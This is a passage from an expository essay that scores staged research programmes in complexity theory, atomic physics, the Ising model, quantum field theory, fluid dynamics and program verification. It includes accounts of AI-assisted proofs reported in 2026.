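A natural proof against general circuits would therefore give a test that distinguishes random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers build functions to defeat this kind of test. A pseudorandom function is a small circuit with a secret key of $k$ bits, and its outputs should look random to anyone without the key. With 20 input bits and a 1,000-bit key, at most $2^{1000}$ of the $2^{1048576}$ possible functions are of this kind, yet no fast test should be able to pick them out.

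The assumption is that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, telling these functions from random ones takes at least $2^{k^{\varepsilon}}$ steps, where $k$ is the key length in bits. If $k=n^{2/\varepsilon}$, the key length is polynomial in $n$, so the circuits are still small, but an attacker needs at least $2^{n^2}$ steps. The test from the natural proof takes only $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c$, which is far fewer once $n$ is large, so it would break the cryptography. So if the assumption is true, no natural proof can show that a problem needs circuits larger than every polynomial.

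The barrier doesn't cover Razborov's monotone bound, because a random function is almost never monotone. But in 1989 Razborov showed that the method he used to prove it could not give strong bounds once NOT gates were allowed.

### The assumption after October 2026

Gödel's theorems need no unproved assumption about how hard a problem is, whereas the natural proofs barrier does, and in October 2026 a related belief turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle as hard as Clique. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c>0$. OpenAI's refutation, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor,

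$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Anthropic published another in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The new algorithm doesn't refute the barrier's assumption. Its exponent is smaller than $cn$ for large $n$ but still eventually exceeds $n^{0.99}$, and the assumption requires only $k^{\varepsilon}$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, which might be 0.1. Refuting it by solving 3-SAT would require a running time of about $2^{n^{o(1)}}$, with an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Fortnow gives the same threshold for fast algorithms for all of NP, and writes that the new algorithm doesn't come close. The algorithm would have refuted the stronger assumption that some pseudorandom generator with a number of gates proportional to $k$ takes $2^{ck}$ steps to break.

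The algorithm also has no practical use against ciphers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Still, complexity theorists had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, and the assumption behind the barrier is also unproven.

### Getting past a barrier

Hilbert's goal required a finitary proof, so a theorem about what finitary methods can do applied to the goal itself. Any valid proof would settle P versus NP, and Razborov and Rudich showed only that a natural proof won't work. Deep learning theory has a similarly limited barrier. Networks in one infinite-width limit provably cannot learn features, but this leaves other limits open.

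A proof can avoid the natural proofs barrier by using a property that is rare or hard to check. Diagonalization, an old technique, uses a rare one. It constructs a single function that differs from every small circuit on at least one input, and it needs no property that random functions share. But in 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that diagonalization faces another barrier, because standard diagonal arguments can't settle whether P equals NP. Such arguments would still work if all computers could consult the same imaginary helper, yet P equals NP with some helpers and not with others. In 2010 Ryan Williams got past both barriers by combining diagonalization with a faster algorithm for analysing circuits. His lower bound covers fixed-depth circuits with extra counting gates, but the problem he proved hard for them comes from a class much larger than NP.

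The most striking case so far involves the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For the matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad-bc$ and the permanent is $ad+bc$. For larger matrices, both formulas have more products, and the permanent still has a plus sign wherever the determinant has a minus. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, computes both for the 3×3 matrix containing the numbers 1 to 9 and gets 0 for the determinant and 450 for the permanent. There are fast ways to compute determinants of any size, but nobody has found one for permanents.

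An algebraic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications. VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that small algebraic circuits can compute, and VNP contains certain enormous sums of VP polynomials, including the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, meaning that small algebraic circuits cannot compute some of the polynomials in VNP. Complexity theorists have long treated this conjecture as a simpler problem to tackle before P ≠ NP.

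Here too researchers began with restricted circuits. Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir proved in 1982 that circuits without subtraction need exponential size to compute the permanent. Noam Nisan in 1991 and Ran Raz in 2004 proved bounds for other restricted models by measuring the rank of a matrix built from the polynomial, but their bounds also applied to the determinant, so they couldn't separate it from the permanent. Others worked on circuits of depth four, because any small algebraic circuit can be flattened to that depth with a known limit on its size. A lower bound clearly above that limit would have proved the conjecture. By 2014 researchers had proved bounds that matched the limit up to a constant in the exponent, but they had done so even for a polynomial inside VP, so the method could not separate easy polynomials from hard ones.

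According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, nobody in more than forty years had proved that unrestricted circuits need more than about $m^2\log m$ operations to compute the permanent of an $m \times m$ matrix. In August 2026 OpenAI announced some stronger bounds. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes one that is still polynomial, of order $n^4/\log n$, for formulas, which are circuits that may use each intermediate result only once.

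On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both found by AI and both with versions that the proof checker Lean has verified. Anthropic's shows that the permanent of an $n\times n$ matrix needs circuits of size

$$2^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)}$$

The function $2^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$ eventually exceeds every polynomial $n^c$, because $n^c = 2^{c\log n}$ and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ grows faster than $c\log n$. It is still far below the size of the best known circuits, which is around $2^n$.

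Anthropic's proof, as Fortnow describes it in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), splits the problem into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s while studying matrix multiplication. A rank argument settles one case and diagonalization settles the other. The proof uses essentially none of the algebraic geometry in Geometric Complexity Theory, the best-known long-term programme for this problem. On a first reading, Aaronson thought the two labs' techniques looked similar, with a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). He credits the diagonalization with avoiding the natural proofs barrier, but could not yet explain how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of the 1975 barrier.

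The algebraic programme scores as "reached by another route", dated November 2026. The step that got past the barrier came from diagonalization, which is much older than the bounds for restricted circuits. The rank argument is related to some of those bounds, though, so they may deserve some of the credit, and a closer study of the proofs could change the score.

A proof of VP ≠ VNP would not settle P versus NP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that the known implication runs the other way, from the circuit form of P ≠ NP to VP ≠ VNP. An algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial whatever numbers go in, while an ordinary computer can manipulate the bits of its input in any way. Fortnow gives an example of how much weaker algebraic circuits could be. A computer can test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero by feeding it random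 numbers, because a nonzero polynomial of low degree rarely equals zero. The corresponding question for an AND of ORs, whether it ever outputs 1, is as hard as Clique.

The original circuit programme therefore counts as "stalled" as of December 2026. Researchers had solved its base cases by 1986, but forty years later nobody has extended those results to general circuits. Experts disagree about how long this will last. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine", while Aaronson would not rule one out within weeks. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result.

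## Case histories from physics

Newton's programme reached the realistic case because each correction was small. Four later programmes also began with fewer particles or dimensions than the problem of interest, but their record is more mixed.

### From hydrogen to helium

In 1913 Niels Bohr published a theory of the atom in three papers. The first dealt mainly with hydrogen, which has one electron, and the others extended the theory to atoms with more electrons and to molecules. Bohr therefore planned from the start to move from the simple case to harder ones.

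Bohr let the electron circle the nucleus according to ordinary mechanics, but allowed only orbits on which its mass times speed times radius is a whole multiple $n$ of a constant, $\hbar$. For one electron and a nucleus with charge $Z$, this gives the energies

$$E_n=-13.6\ \text{eV}\times\frac{Z^2}{n^2}$$

where an electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy suited to atoms. An atom emits light when its electron drops to a lower orbit, and the light carries off the difference in energy. A drop from $n=3$ to $n=2$ in hydrogen releases 1.89 eV, which is red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, a line that astronomers knew well.

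The formula also works for a helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons. With $Z=2$, its light should have exactly four times the frequency of hydrogen's. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr answered that the nucleus also moves slightly. He corrected for this, as Newton had for the sun's motion, and calculated 4.00163.

Ordinary helium was much harder. Bohr put its two electrons at opposite ends of one circular orbit. Each electron is twice as far from the other as from the nucleus, so their repulsion reduces the effective nuclear charge from 2 to 1.75. Removing both electrons should then take $2\times13.6\times1.75^2$, or 83.3 eV. Removing the second one alone takes 54.4 eV, so the first should take 28.9 eV. The measured value is 24.6 eV. In 1922 and 1923 John Van Vleck and Hendrik Kramers separately tried orbits tilted relative to each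 other, and their answers were about 4 eV too low. Max Born and Werner Heisenberg then calculated helium's excited states with methods that astronomers use for planets, but their results didn't match the observed spectrum either.

Helium has two electrons that repel each other, while hydrogen has only one electron. Without this repulsion, helium would be two separate one-electron problems, with a total energy of −108.8 eV. The true figure is −79.0 eV, so the repulsion changes the energy by more than a quarter. It also makes the force on each electron depend on the other's position. Most orbits of such a system never settle into a regular pattern, and Albert Einstein pointed out in 1917 that rules like Bohr's apply only to regular motion.

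Quantum mechanics, which Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others developed in 1925 and 1926, dropped the orbits. It describes helium by a wave function $\psi$ that depends on the positions of both electrons at once. In units that set the constants to 1, the equation for it is

$$\left[-\tfrac12\nabla_1^2-\tfrac12\nabla_2^2-\frac{2}{r_1}-\frac{2}{r_2}+\frac{1}{r_{12}}\right]\psi=E\psi$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the electrons' distances from the nucleus and $r_{12}$ is the distance between them. Without the last term, the equation would split into two hydrogen equations. With it, nobody has found an exact solution in ordinary functions, but an exact solution isn't necessary. Any trial wave function gives an average energy at or above the true lowest energy, so a physicist can keep adjusting the trial function to bring the energy down. If each electron has a hydrogen wave function with an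 adjusted nuclear charge, the best result is −77.5 eV. In 1929 Egil Hylleraas included $r_{12}$ in the trial function, which lets the electrons avoid each other, and got within about 0.04 eV of the right answer with only three terms.

This case scores as "reached by another route". Bohr solved hydrogen in 1913 with a rule for choosing orbits, but that rule did not extend to helium, and physicists didn't have an accurate answer for helium until 1929. There is some argument for "carried over", because Bohr's rule about the energy of the emitted light survived and Heisenberg arrived at quantum mechanics partly by reworking Bohr's theory. In 1991 Gregory Ezra and colleagues did calculate approximate energies for helium from classical orbits, but they used a theory of chaotic motion that didn't exist in the 1920s.

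Schrödinger also began the new theory with hydrogen, and it did carry over to helium because his equation was already right for two electrons. Hylleraas only had to find a good way to approximate its solution.

### The Ising model

Iron loses its magnetism when heated above about 770 °C. An abrupt change like this at a particular temperature is called a phase transition. In 1920 Wilhelm Lenz proposed a simple model of a magnet and gave it to a student, Ernst Ising, to work out. In the model, each atom is a "spin" that points either up ($s=+1$) or down ($s=-1$), and only neighbours affect each other. A pair of neighbours has energy $-J$ if they agree and $+J$ if they disagree. The question was whether such short-range forces could make a whole solid magnetic.

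Ising solved the model for a single line of spins. We can get the main result by looking at the bonds between neighbours instead of at the spins. At temperature $T$, a bond's two spins agree with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{K}}{e^{K}+e^{-K}},\qquad K=\frac{J}{kT}$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. In a line, each bond is independent of the others. The product $s_is_{i+1}$ is $+1$ if neighbours agree and $-1$ if they disagree, so its average is $p-(1-p)=\tanh K$. The product of two spins that are $r$ places apart equals the product of the $r$ bonds between them, and therefore

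$$\langle s_0s_r\rangle=(\tanh K)^r$$

If this average levelled off above zero as the distance between spins grew, most of the spins would point the same way and the line would be a magnet. But $\tanh K$ is less than 1 at every temperature above absolute zero, so the average falls towards zero and the line has no phase transition. At $K=2$, for example, about 98% of neighbours agree, yet the average is only 0.026 for spins 100 places apart.

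Ising showed that the one-dimensional model has no phase transition, then argued from an approximate calculation that the three-dimensional model has none either. He was wrong, but physicists believed him for some years. Heisenberg cited Ising's result in 1928 as a reason to look for a different theory of magnetism.

Rudolf Peierls found the mistake in 1936 by considering how much it costs to reverse a group of spins. In a line, a reversed stretch has only two ends, so it costs $4J$ whether it contains ten spins or a million. Heat will therefore create long reversed stretches at any temperature. In a square grid, a reversed island has a boundary all the way round, and every unit of boundary costs $2J$. A particular boundary of length $L$ then appears with probability at most $e^{-2KL}$. The number of possible boundaries also grows with $L$, but there are at most $(L/2)\,3^{L-1}$ of them around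 a given spin, because a path on the grid has at most three ways to continue at each step. If the spins at the grid's outer edge all point up, then

$$P(\text{a given spin points down})\le\sum_{L=4,6,8,\dots}\frac{L}{2}\,3^{L-1}e^{-2KL}$$

At $K=2$ the sum is about 0.000006, so fewer than one spin in 100,000 points down, however large the grid is. The two-dimensional model is therefore a magnet at this value of $K$, while the line is not. The argument also works in three dimensions, with closed surfaces in place of loops. Robert Griffiths and Roland Dobrushin repaired some gaps in the argument in the 1960s.

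Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional Ising model exactly in 1944 and found the transition at $K=\tfrac12\ln(1+\sqrt2)$, or about 0.44. As the temperature rises to its critical value $T_c$, the magnetization falls to zero in proportion to $(T_c-T)^{1/8}$. Such powers are called critical exponents. The best earlier theory, in which each spin responds to the average of all the others, had predicted 1/2.

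By 2024, eighty years after Onsager's paper, nobody had found a comparable solution in three dimensions. Physicists calculated the exponents another way. Leo Kadanoff suggested in 1966 that they replace small blocks of spins with single spins, work out how strongly the new spins affect each other, and repeat. Kenneth Wilson turned this into a method of calculation, the renormalization group, in 1971. The line shows how it works. If we average over every second spin, the remaining ones form another line with a weaker coupling $K'$, where

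$$\tanh K'=(\tanh K)^2$$

If $K$ starts at 2, seven rounds reduce $\tanh K$ from 0.96 to less than 0.01, so distant spins hardly affect each other. In two or three dimensions, the coupling shrinks if the magnet starts above its critical temperature and grows if it starts below. At exactly the critical temperature, the description approaches a form that no longer changes from round to round, and the exponents depend only on that form.

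Many different starting models approach the same fixed form, because most of their microscopic details fade as the rounds go on. This property, called universality, is why such a crude model can predict measurements on real materials. The exponents depend on a few general features, mainly the number of dimensions and the number of directions in which the spins can point. A magnet and a liquid can have the same exponents, because a small region of fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable is either dense or thin, much as a spin is either up or down. In 1945 Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, including argon, oxygen and methane, and found that the difference between liquid and gas vanishes roughly as $(T_c-T)^{1/3}$ in all of them. The critical temperature $T_c$ does depend on the microscopic details, so the Ising model can't predict it for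 a real substance.

In 1972 Wilson and Michael Fisher calculated the exponents by treating the number of dimensions as $4-\varepsilon$. The old value of 1/2 for the magnetization exponent is right in four dimensions, and the first correction is $-\varepsilon/6$. Setting $\varepsilon=1$ for three dimensions gives 1/3. The most precise value now comes from the conformal bootstrap, which doesn't use a grid of spins. Physicists assume that the system at its critical point looks the same under changes of scale and certain other transformations, write down the consistency conditions that follow, and rule out exponents that violate them. By 2024 this had narrowed the magnetization exponent to about 0.32642. The assumption is very well supported, but nobody had proved it for the three-dimensional grid by then.

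Ising's plan counts as "reached by another route", with the note "reversed answer" because the line gave the opposite answer to the solid. Peierls settled the question about solids eleven years later without using Ising's solution, and calculating the critical exponents took another 36 years. The model has since been a great success because of universality, and some deep learning theorists hope for something similar in their own field, but Ising's solution of the line gave no indication of universality.

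### Quantum fields in four dimensions

Quantum field theory describes particles as disturbances in fields that fill space and time. By the 1950s physicists could use it to predict some measurements very accurately, but their calculations produced infinite quantities that they had to subtract. Mathematicians wanted to know whether there was a consistent theory behind the calculations. They listed the properties such a theory should have and set out to construct an example with particles that affect one another in four-dimensional spacetime (three dimensions of space and one of time).

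The standard base case is the φ⁴ model. It has a single field, with a value $\varphi(x)$ at each point of spacetime, and its energy includes a term proportional to $\lambda\varphi^4$. Particles don't interact if $\lambda$ is zero, but they should scatter off each other if it is positive. To construct the model, mathematicians replace spacetime with a grid of spacing $a$, which keeps every quantity finite, and then let $a$ shrink to zero while adjusting $\lambda$ and the particle's mass. The construction succeeds if the grid models approach a limit with the required properties in which particles still scatter.

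James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, building on work by Edward Nelson, did most of this for two spacetime dimensions around 1970. By 1976 they and several others had also constructed the model in three. The lower dimensions help because the strength of the interaction at the scale of the grid is proportional to

$$\lambda\,a^{4-d}$$

in $d$ dimensions. For $d=2$ or $d=3$ this goes to zero with $a$, so at very short distances, where the infinities arise, the particles behave almost as if they didn't interact. In four dimensions $a^{4-d}$ is always 1 and provides no such help.

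An approximate calculation had suggested early on that the four-dimensional construction might fail. If $\lambda_0$ is the strength of the interaction on the grid and $m$ is the particle's mass, the strength that an experimenter would measure is about

$$\lambda=\frac{\lambda_0}{1+\dfrac{3\lambda_0}{16\pi^2}\ln\dfrac{1}{ma}}$$

However large $\lambda_0$ is, this can't exceed $16\pi^2/\big(3\ln(1/ma)\big)$, which goes to zero very slowly as the grid gets finer. The bound is about 1.3 when the spacing is $10^{17}$ times smaller than the particle's natural length $1/m$, and still about 0.67 when it is $10^{34}$ times smaller. The formula is reliable only when the interaction is weak, so it could not settle the matter.

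Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin settled it in a paper published in 2021, by proving that the four-dimensional φ⁴ model is trivial. In this field "trivial" has an exact meaning. For any four points, the average of the product of the field's values is what one gets by multiplying averages over pairs,

$$\langle\varphi_1\varphi_2\varphi_3\varphi_4\rangle=\langle\varphi_1\varphi_2\rangle\langle\varphi_3\varphi_4\rangle+\langle\varphi_1\varphi_3\rangle\langle\varphi_2\varphi_4\rangle+\langle\varphi_1\varphi_4\rangle\langle\varphi_2\varphi_3\rangle$$

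and similarly for larger numbers of points. Any scattering would show up as a difference between the two sides. There is none, so the limit exists but its particles ignore each other.

Their proof uses the Ising model, because a φ⁴ field on a grid can be approximated by adding up many Ising spins at each point. The difference between the two sides can then be expressed through random paths that meet each other. Two random paths meet easily in two or three dimensions and usually miss in five or more. Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich had used this in the early 1980s to prove triviality above four dimensions. In four dimensions, the borderline case, the paths do meet, but the effect still fades at a logarithmic rate. The theorem covers limits of the usual grid models, so it doesn't exclude a four-dimensional φ⁴ theory built in a quite different way, though few people expect one.

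This result is not a serious problem for physicists. The Higgs field has a φ⁴-type interaction, but its equations remain accurate unless they are applied at arbitrarily short distances. The result was a more serious problem for the mathematicians' plan, because the model they had constructed twice was the wrong one to extend to four dimensions.

Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, is a better candidate. Its interaction becomes weaker at short distances, so physicists expect the construction to work. Proving this, and that the lightest particle has a mass above zero, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), six of the seven, including Yang–Mills, were still open at the start of September 2026. The φ⁴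 programme therefore scores as "stalled" as of that month, fifty years after the three-dimensional construction. The φ⁴ model itself gets the "reversed answer" note.

### Smooth flow in two dimensions

Another of the Millennium Problems is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids that can't be compressed, as water nearly is:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p=\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

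Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force, such as stirring. When $\nu = 0$, these equations are the Euler equations, which date from 1755. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth, with no jumps or infinite values, always stays smooth. If some quantity becomes infinite after a finite time, the flow "blows up".

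Jean Leray and others proved in the 1930s that two-dimensional flows stay smooth for all time. We can see why, and why the proof doesn't extend, from the vorticity $\omega$, which measures how fast the fluid spins at each point. Without viscosity or an outside force, it satisfies

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)\omega=(\omega\cdot\nabla)u$$

The left side describes fluid carrying its spin along, and the right side describes stretching. If the flow stretches a spinning tube of fluid, the tube becomes thinner and spins faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. In two dimensions the axis of spin is perpendicular to the flow, so the flow can't stretch anything along it. The right side is therefore zero, and the maximum vorticity stays constant. In three dimensions, stretching can make the vorticity grow at a rate that depends on the vorticity. If the rate were simply $d\omega/dt=\omega^2$,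 a vorticity that started at $\omega_0$ would become infinite at time $1/\omega_0$.

Viscosity counteracts this growth by smoothing the flow, and the total energy also limits it. But in three dimensions the energy limit is weak at small scales. A copy of a whirl at half the size and twice the speed has four times as much energy per unit of volume and an eighth of the volume, so it has only half the energy. The limit on total energy therefore doesn't rule out ever smaller and faster whirls. In two dimensions the small copy has a quarter of the area, so it has as much energy as the original.

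### Models that blow up

Other mathematicians started from simplified equations in which they could prove that a blowup happens, and tried to bring these closer to real fluids.

In 1985 Peter Constantin, Peter Lax and Andrew Majda proposed a one-dimensional equation that keeps the stretching and drops everything else:

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t}=\omega\,H(\omega)$$

$H$ is the Hilbert transform, which combines the vorticity at all points into a stand-in for the velocity gradient. For example, it turns $\cos x$ into $\sin x$. The equation has an explicit solution, and for a flow that starts as $\cos x$ it is

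$$\omega(x,t)=\frac{4\cos x}{4+t^2-4t\sin x}$$

At time 2 the denominator reaches zero at $x=\pi/2$, and the vorticity near that point grows without limit. In 1990 Salvatore De Gregorio put the transport of vorticity back into the equation. Computer experiments suggested that transport could prevent the blowup, so the simplified equation might have blown up only because it left transport out. In 2021 Jiajie Chen, Thomas Hou and De Huang proved that De Gregorio's equation can also blow up from smooth initial data on an infinite line. They used a computer to find an approximate solution that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and proved that a true solution stays close to it.

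Tao's *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (2014) changed the real equation in another way. It replaced the term $(u\cdot\nabla)u$ with an average of rotated, rescaled and otherwise altered copies of that term. The new equation obeys the same energy law and satisfies nearly all the same upper bounds, yet some of its solutions blow up. Any proof of smoothness that used only those bounds and the energy law would therefore also apply to the averaged equation, where smoothness is false. This barrier theorem ruled out a large class of attempts to extend the two-dimensional result, twelve years before anyone knew the answer in three dimensions.

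In 2021, Tarek Elgindi published a proof of blowup for the three-dimensional Euler equations themselves, but his starting flow was slightly rough, with a velocity gradient that existed everywhere but was not smooth. Chen and Hou removed the roughness but added a wall. Hou and Guo Luo had found numerical signs of a blowup where a swirling flow meets the side of a cylinder, and Chen and Hou proved it in 2022 with computer-assisted estimates. Peltz (2022), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations*, presented the result as a big step towards Navier–Stokes, which includes viscosity and has no wall in the prize problem.

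Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had been working on a different method. They allowed an outside force and built the blowup in layers, adding smaller and smaller ripples to a flow. Tao (2026) explained in a post that the large-scale flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the large-scale flow. In 2024 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used the method, with a smooth force, on a simpler equation for fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand. The force's smoothness matters because a rough force could introduce the singularity directly.

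In September 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with extensive help from AI, extended the layered method to two more equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations with a smooth force. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, Tao (2026) thought their variant of the method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes as well.

### The proofs of 2026

On 8 September, within a day of Alpöge and Buckmaster's release, OpenAI published a proof that three-dimensional Navier–Stokes flows can blow up under a smooth force. About 10,000 AI agents had produced it, and Lean had verified it. The fluid starts at rest. As Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, explain, the construction begins with a flow around an axis that becomes singular at time 1. By itself this flow would require a singular force. Small oscillations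 added to it supply the missing stresses, so that only a smooth force remains. The total energy stays bounded, while the greatest speed grows at least as fast as a constant times

$$(1-t)^{-(1+\delta)/2}$$

for some small positive $\delta$. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as having established statements C and D of the official problem, the two that assert a breakdown and allow a smooth force.

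Without a force, the problem was still open. Lei and Ren show that the force can be arbitrarily small if the fluid is already moving at the start. But *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that, under certain bounds, flows that collapse in the same nearly symmetrical way stay regular if the force is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. A force of zero is analytic, so this result also applies to the unforced problem. The forced proof was therefore a poor base case for the unforced problem, even though the two equations differ by a single term.

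OpenAI also released a proof that Euler flows can blow up with no force. Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing*, sets out its layered construction. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, followed in November with a proof built in much the same way. In both, each layer is a wave with a direction and frequency $k$ and an amplitude $\mathbf a$. If $D$ is the velocity gradient of the flow so far, the wave changes according to

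$$k'=-D^{T}k,\qquad \mathbf a'=-D\mathbf a+\frac{2\,(k\cdot D\mathbf a)}{|k|^2}\,k$$

The first equation describes how the flow turns and squeezes the wave. The second describes how the flow strengthens the wave, and includes a pressure term that keeps the fluid incompressible. Alpöge and colleagues show that one layer can amplify the next by at least a constant times $e^{1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a ratio between two parts of the background gradient. The exponential is about 22,000 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 485 million for $\varepsilon=0.0025$. The amplified wave must also end up at the angle needed to amplify the next one, and under the same two equations it does. The growth periods get short enough to add up to a finite time. At that time the vorticity is infinite at one point, although the fluid's speed has stayed bounded.

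Alpöge and Buckmaster also proved in November that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up without a force. This settles the original question, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) traces back about ninety years.

The Euler proof fairly clearly builds on work on simplified models. Alpöge and colleagues write that their construction follows the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it for the porous-material equation and for Euler flows with a force. Alpöge and colleagues added a way of choosing the initial velocity at each step so that no force is left over.

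Tao (2026) gives the best short account of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He calls its strategy "one of the expected paths to this result". Alpöge and Buckmaster computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao doesn't trace where this strategy came from, but Chen, Hou and Huang used the same approach for De Gregorio's one-dimensional equation, and Chen and Hou used it for Euler flow beside a wall. Mathematicians had therefore used the overall plan on simpler equations before anyone applied it to unforced Navier–Stokes, though many of the detailed estimates must be new.

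It is harder to judge how much OpenAI's forced proof drew on earlier work. According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, said that it followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But an OpenAI statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison says that the proofs "differ significantly". Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted the pair's method after hearing of their progress, which the company denies. Lei and Ren's description suggests that the structures differ, because the forced proof starts from a background that is already singular, whereas the layered method builds the singularity out of the waves.

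Two staged plans aimed at the same realistic case here, so they need separate scores. The plan to extend the two-dimensional proof of smoothness scores as "reached by another route", with the "reversed answer" note, and the interval from its base case was about ninety years. The plan to work up from equations that blow up scores as "carried over", and the interval from the equation of Constantin, Lax and Majda was 41 years. This score rests mainly on the later models. The 1985 equation showed that stretching alone can cause a blowup, but its explicit solution has no counterpart in three dimensions, and mathematicians could probably have found the final proofs without it.

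The reversal has had little practical effect. A few days before the first proof, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and meteorologists already know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do, and that an answer either way would not radically change how they model the weather or the climate.

### Dimension and the reversed answers

In three of these five plans, the realistic case had the opposite answer to the simplified one, and all three had simplified the problem by removing dimensions. We shouldn't read much into the proportion, since people still tell Ising's story partly because of his mistake. The common cause is more informative. In each case, a quantity that decides the outcome scales as length to a power that depends on the number of dimensions $d$, so the extra dimension changes whether it grows, shrinks or stays the same as length increases.

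| Plan | Deciding quantity | Base case | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model | Cost of reversing a block of spins $L$ wide, about $L^{d-1}$ | Constant ($d=1$) | Grows with $L$ ($d=3$) |
| φ⁴ model | Strength of the interaction at grid spacing $a$, about $\lambda a^{4-d}$ | Vanishes as $a$ shrinks ($d=2,3$) | Does not vanish ($d=4$) |
| Smooth flow | Energy of a whirl of size $\ell$ with speed proportional to $1/\ell$, about $\ell^{d-2}$ | Constant ($d=2$) | Vanishes as $\ell$ shrinks ($d=3$) |

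Adding a dimension to a model changes it far more than Jupiter's pull changes another planet's orbit around the Sun. Wilson and Fisher made the change gradual by treating the number of dimensions as a continuous variable. They started from four dimensions, where the simple mean-field theory gives the right critical exponents, and moved down to three. Starting from Ising's one-dimensional model would have been much harder, because the phase transition they wanted to study doesn't occur there.

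Each estimate in the table takes a few lines, and researchers could have made it as soon as they had solved the base case. None of them proves the answer in the realistic case. For example, the estimate for fluids shows that energy alone can't prevent a blowup, but it doesn't show that one happens, and many experts spent decades trying to prove that none does. It also shows that the reason for smoothness in two dimensions is missing in three, so the two-dimensional case isn't evidence about the three-dimensional answer.

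## Program verification: from small proofs to kernels and compilers

In program verification, the realistic case differs from the base case mainly in size, whereas in several of the physics cases adding one dimension reversed the answer. Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it is supposed to do. In the 1960s computer scientists could do this for programs of a few lines and hoped eventually to do it for the software that people depend on.

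### A proof about one short loop

The British computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare presented the best-known method in 1969, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. It uses statements of the form

$$P\,\{Q\}\,R$$

which computer scientists now call Hoare triples. $Q$ is a piece of program, and $P$ and $R$ are conditions on its variables. The triple means that if $P$ is true before $Q$ runs, and $Q$ finishes, then $R$ is true afterwards. For example, if $x=4$ before the instruction $x:=x+1$, then $x=5$ after it.

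Hoare's main example divides a whole number $x$ by another, $y$, using repeated subtraction:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do (r := r − y; q := 1 + q)
```

With $x=17$ and $y=5$, $r$ goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, while $q$ increases to 3. So 17 divided by 5 is 3, with remainder 2.

A tester can try many pairs of numbers, but a proof has to cover all of them, and the loop may go round any number of times. Hoare dealt with this by finding a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and remains true after every round. Here it is $x=r+yq$. At the start $r=x$ and $q=0$, so it is true. Each round replaces $r$ with $r-y$ and $q$ with $1+q$, and

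$$(r-y)+y(1+q)=r+yq$$

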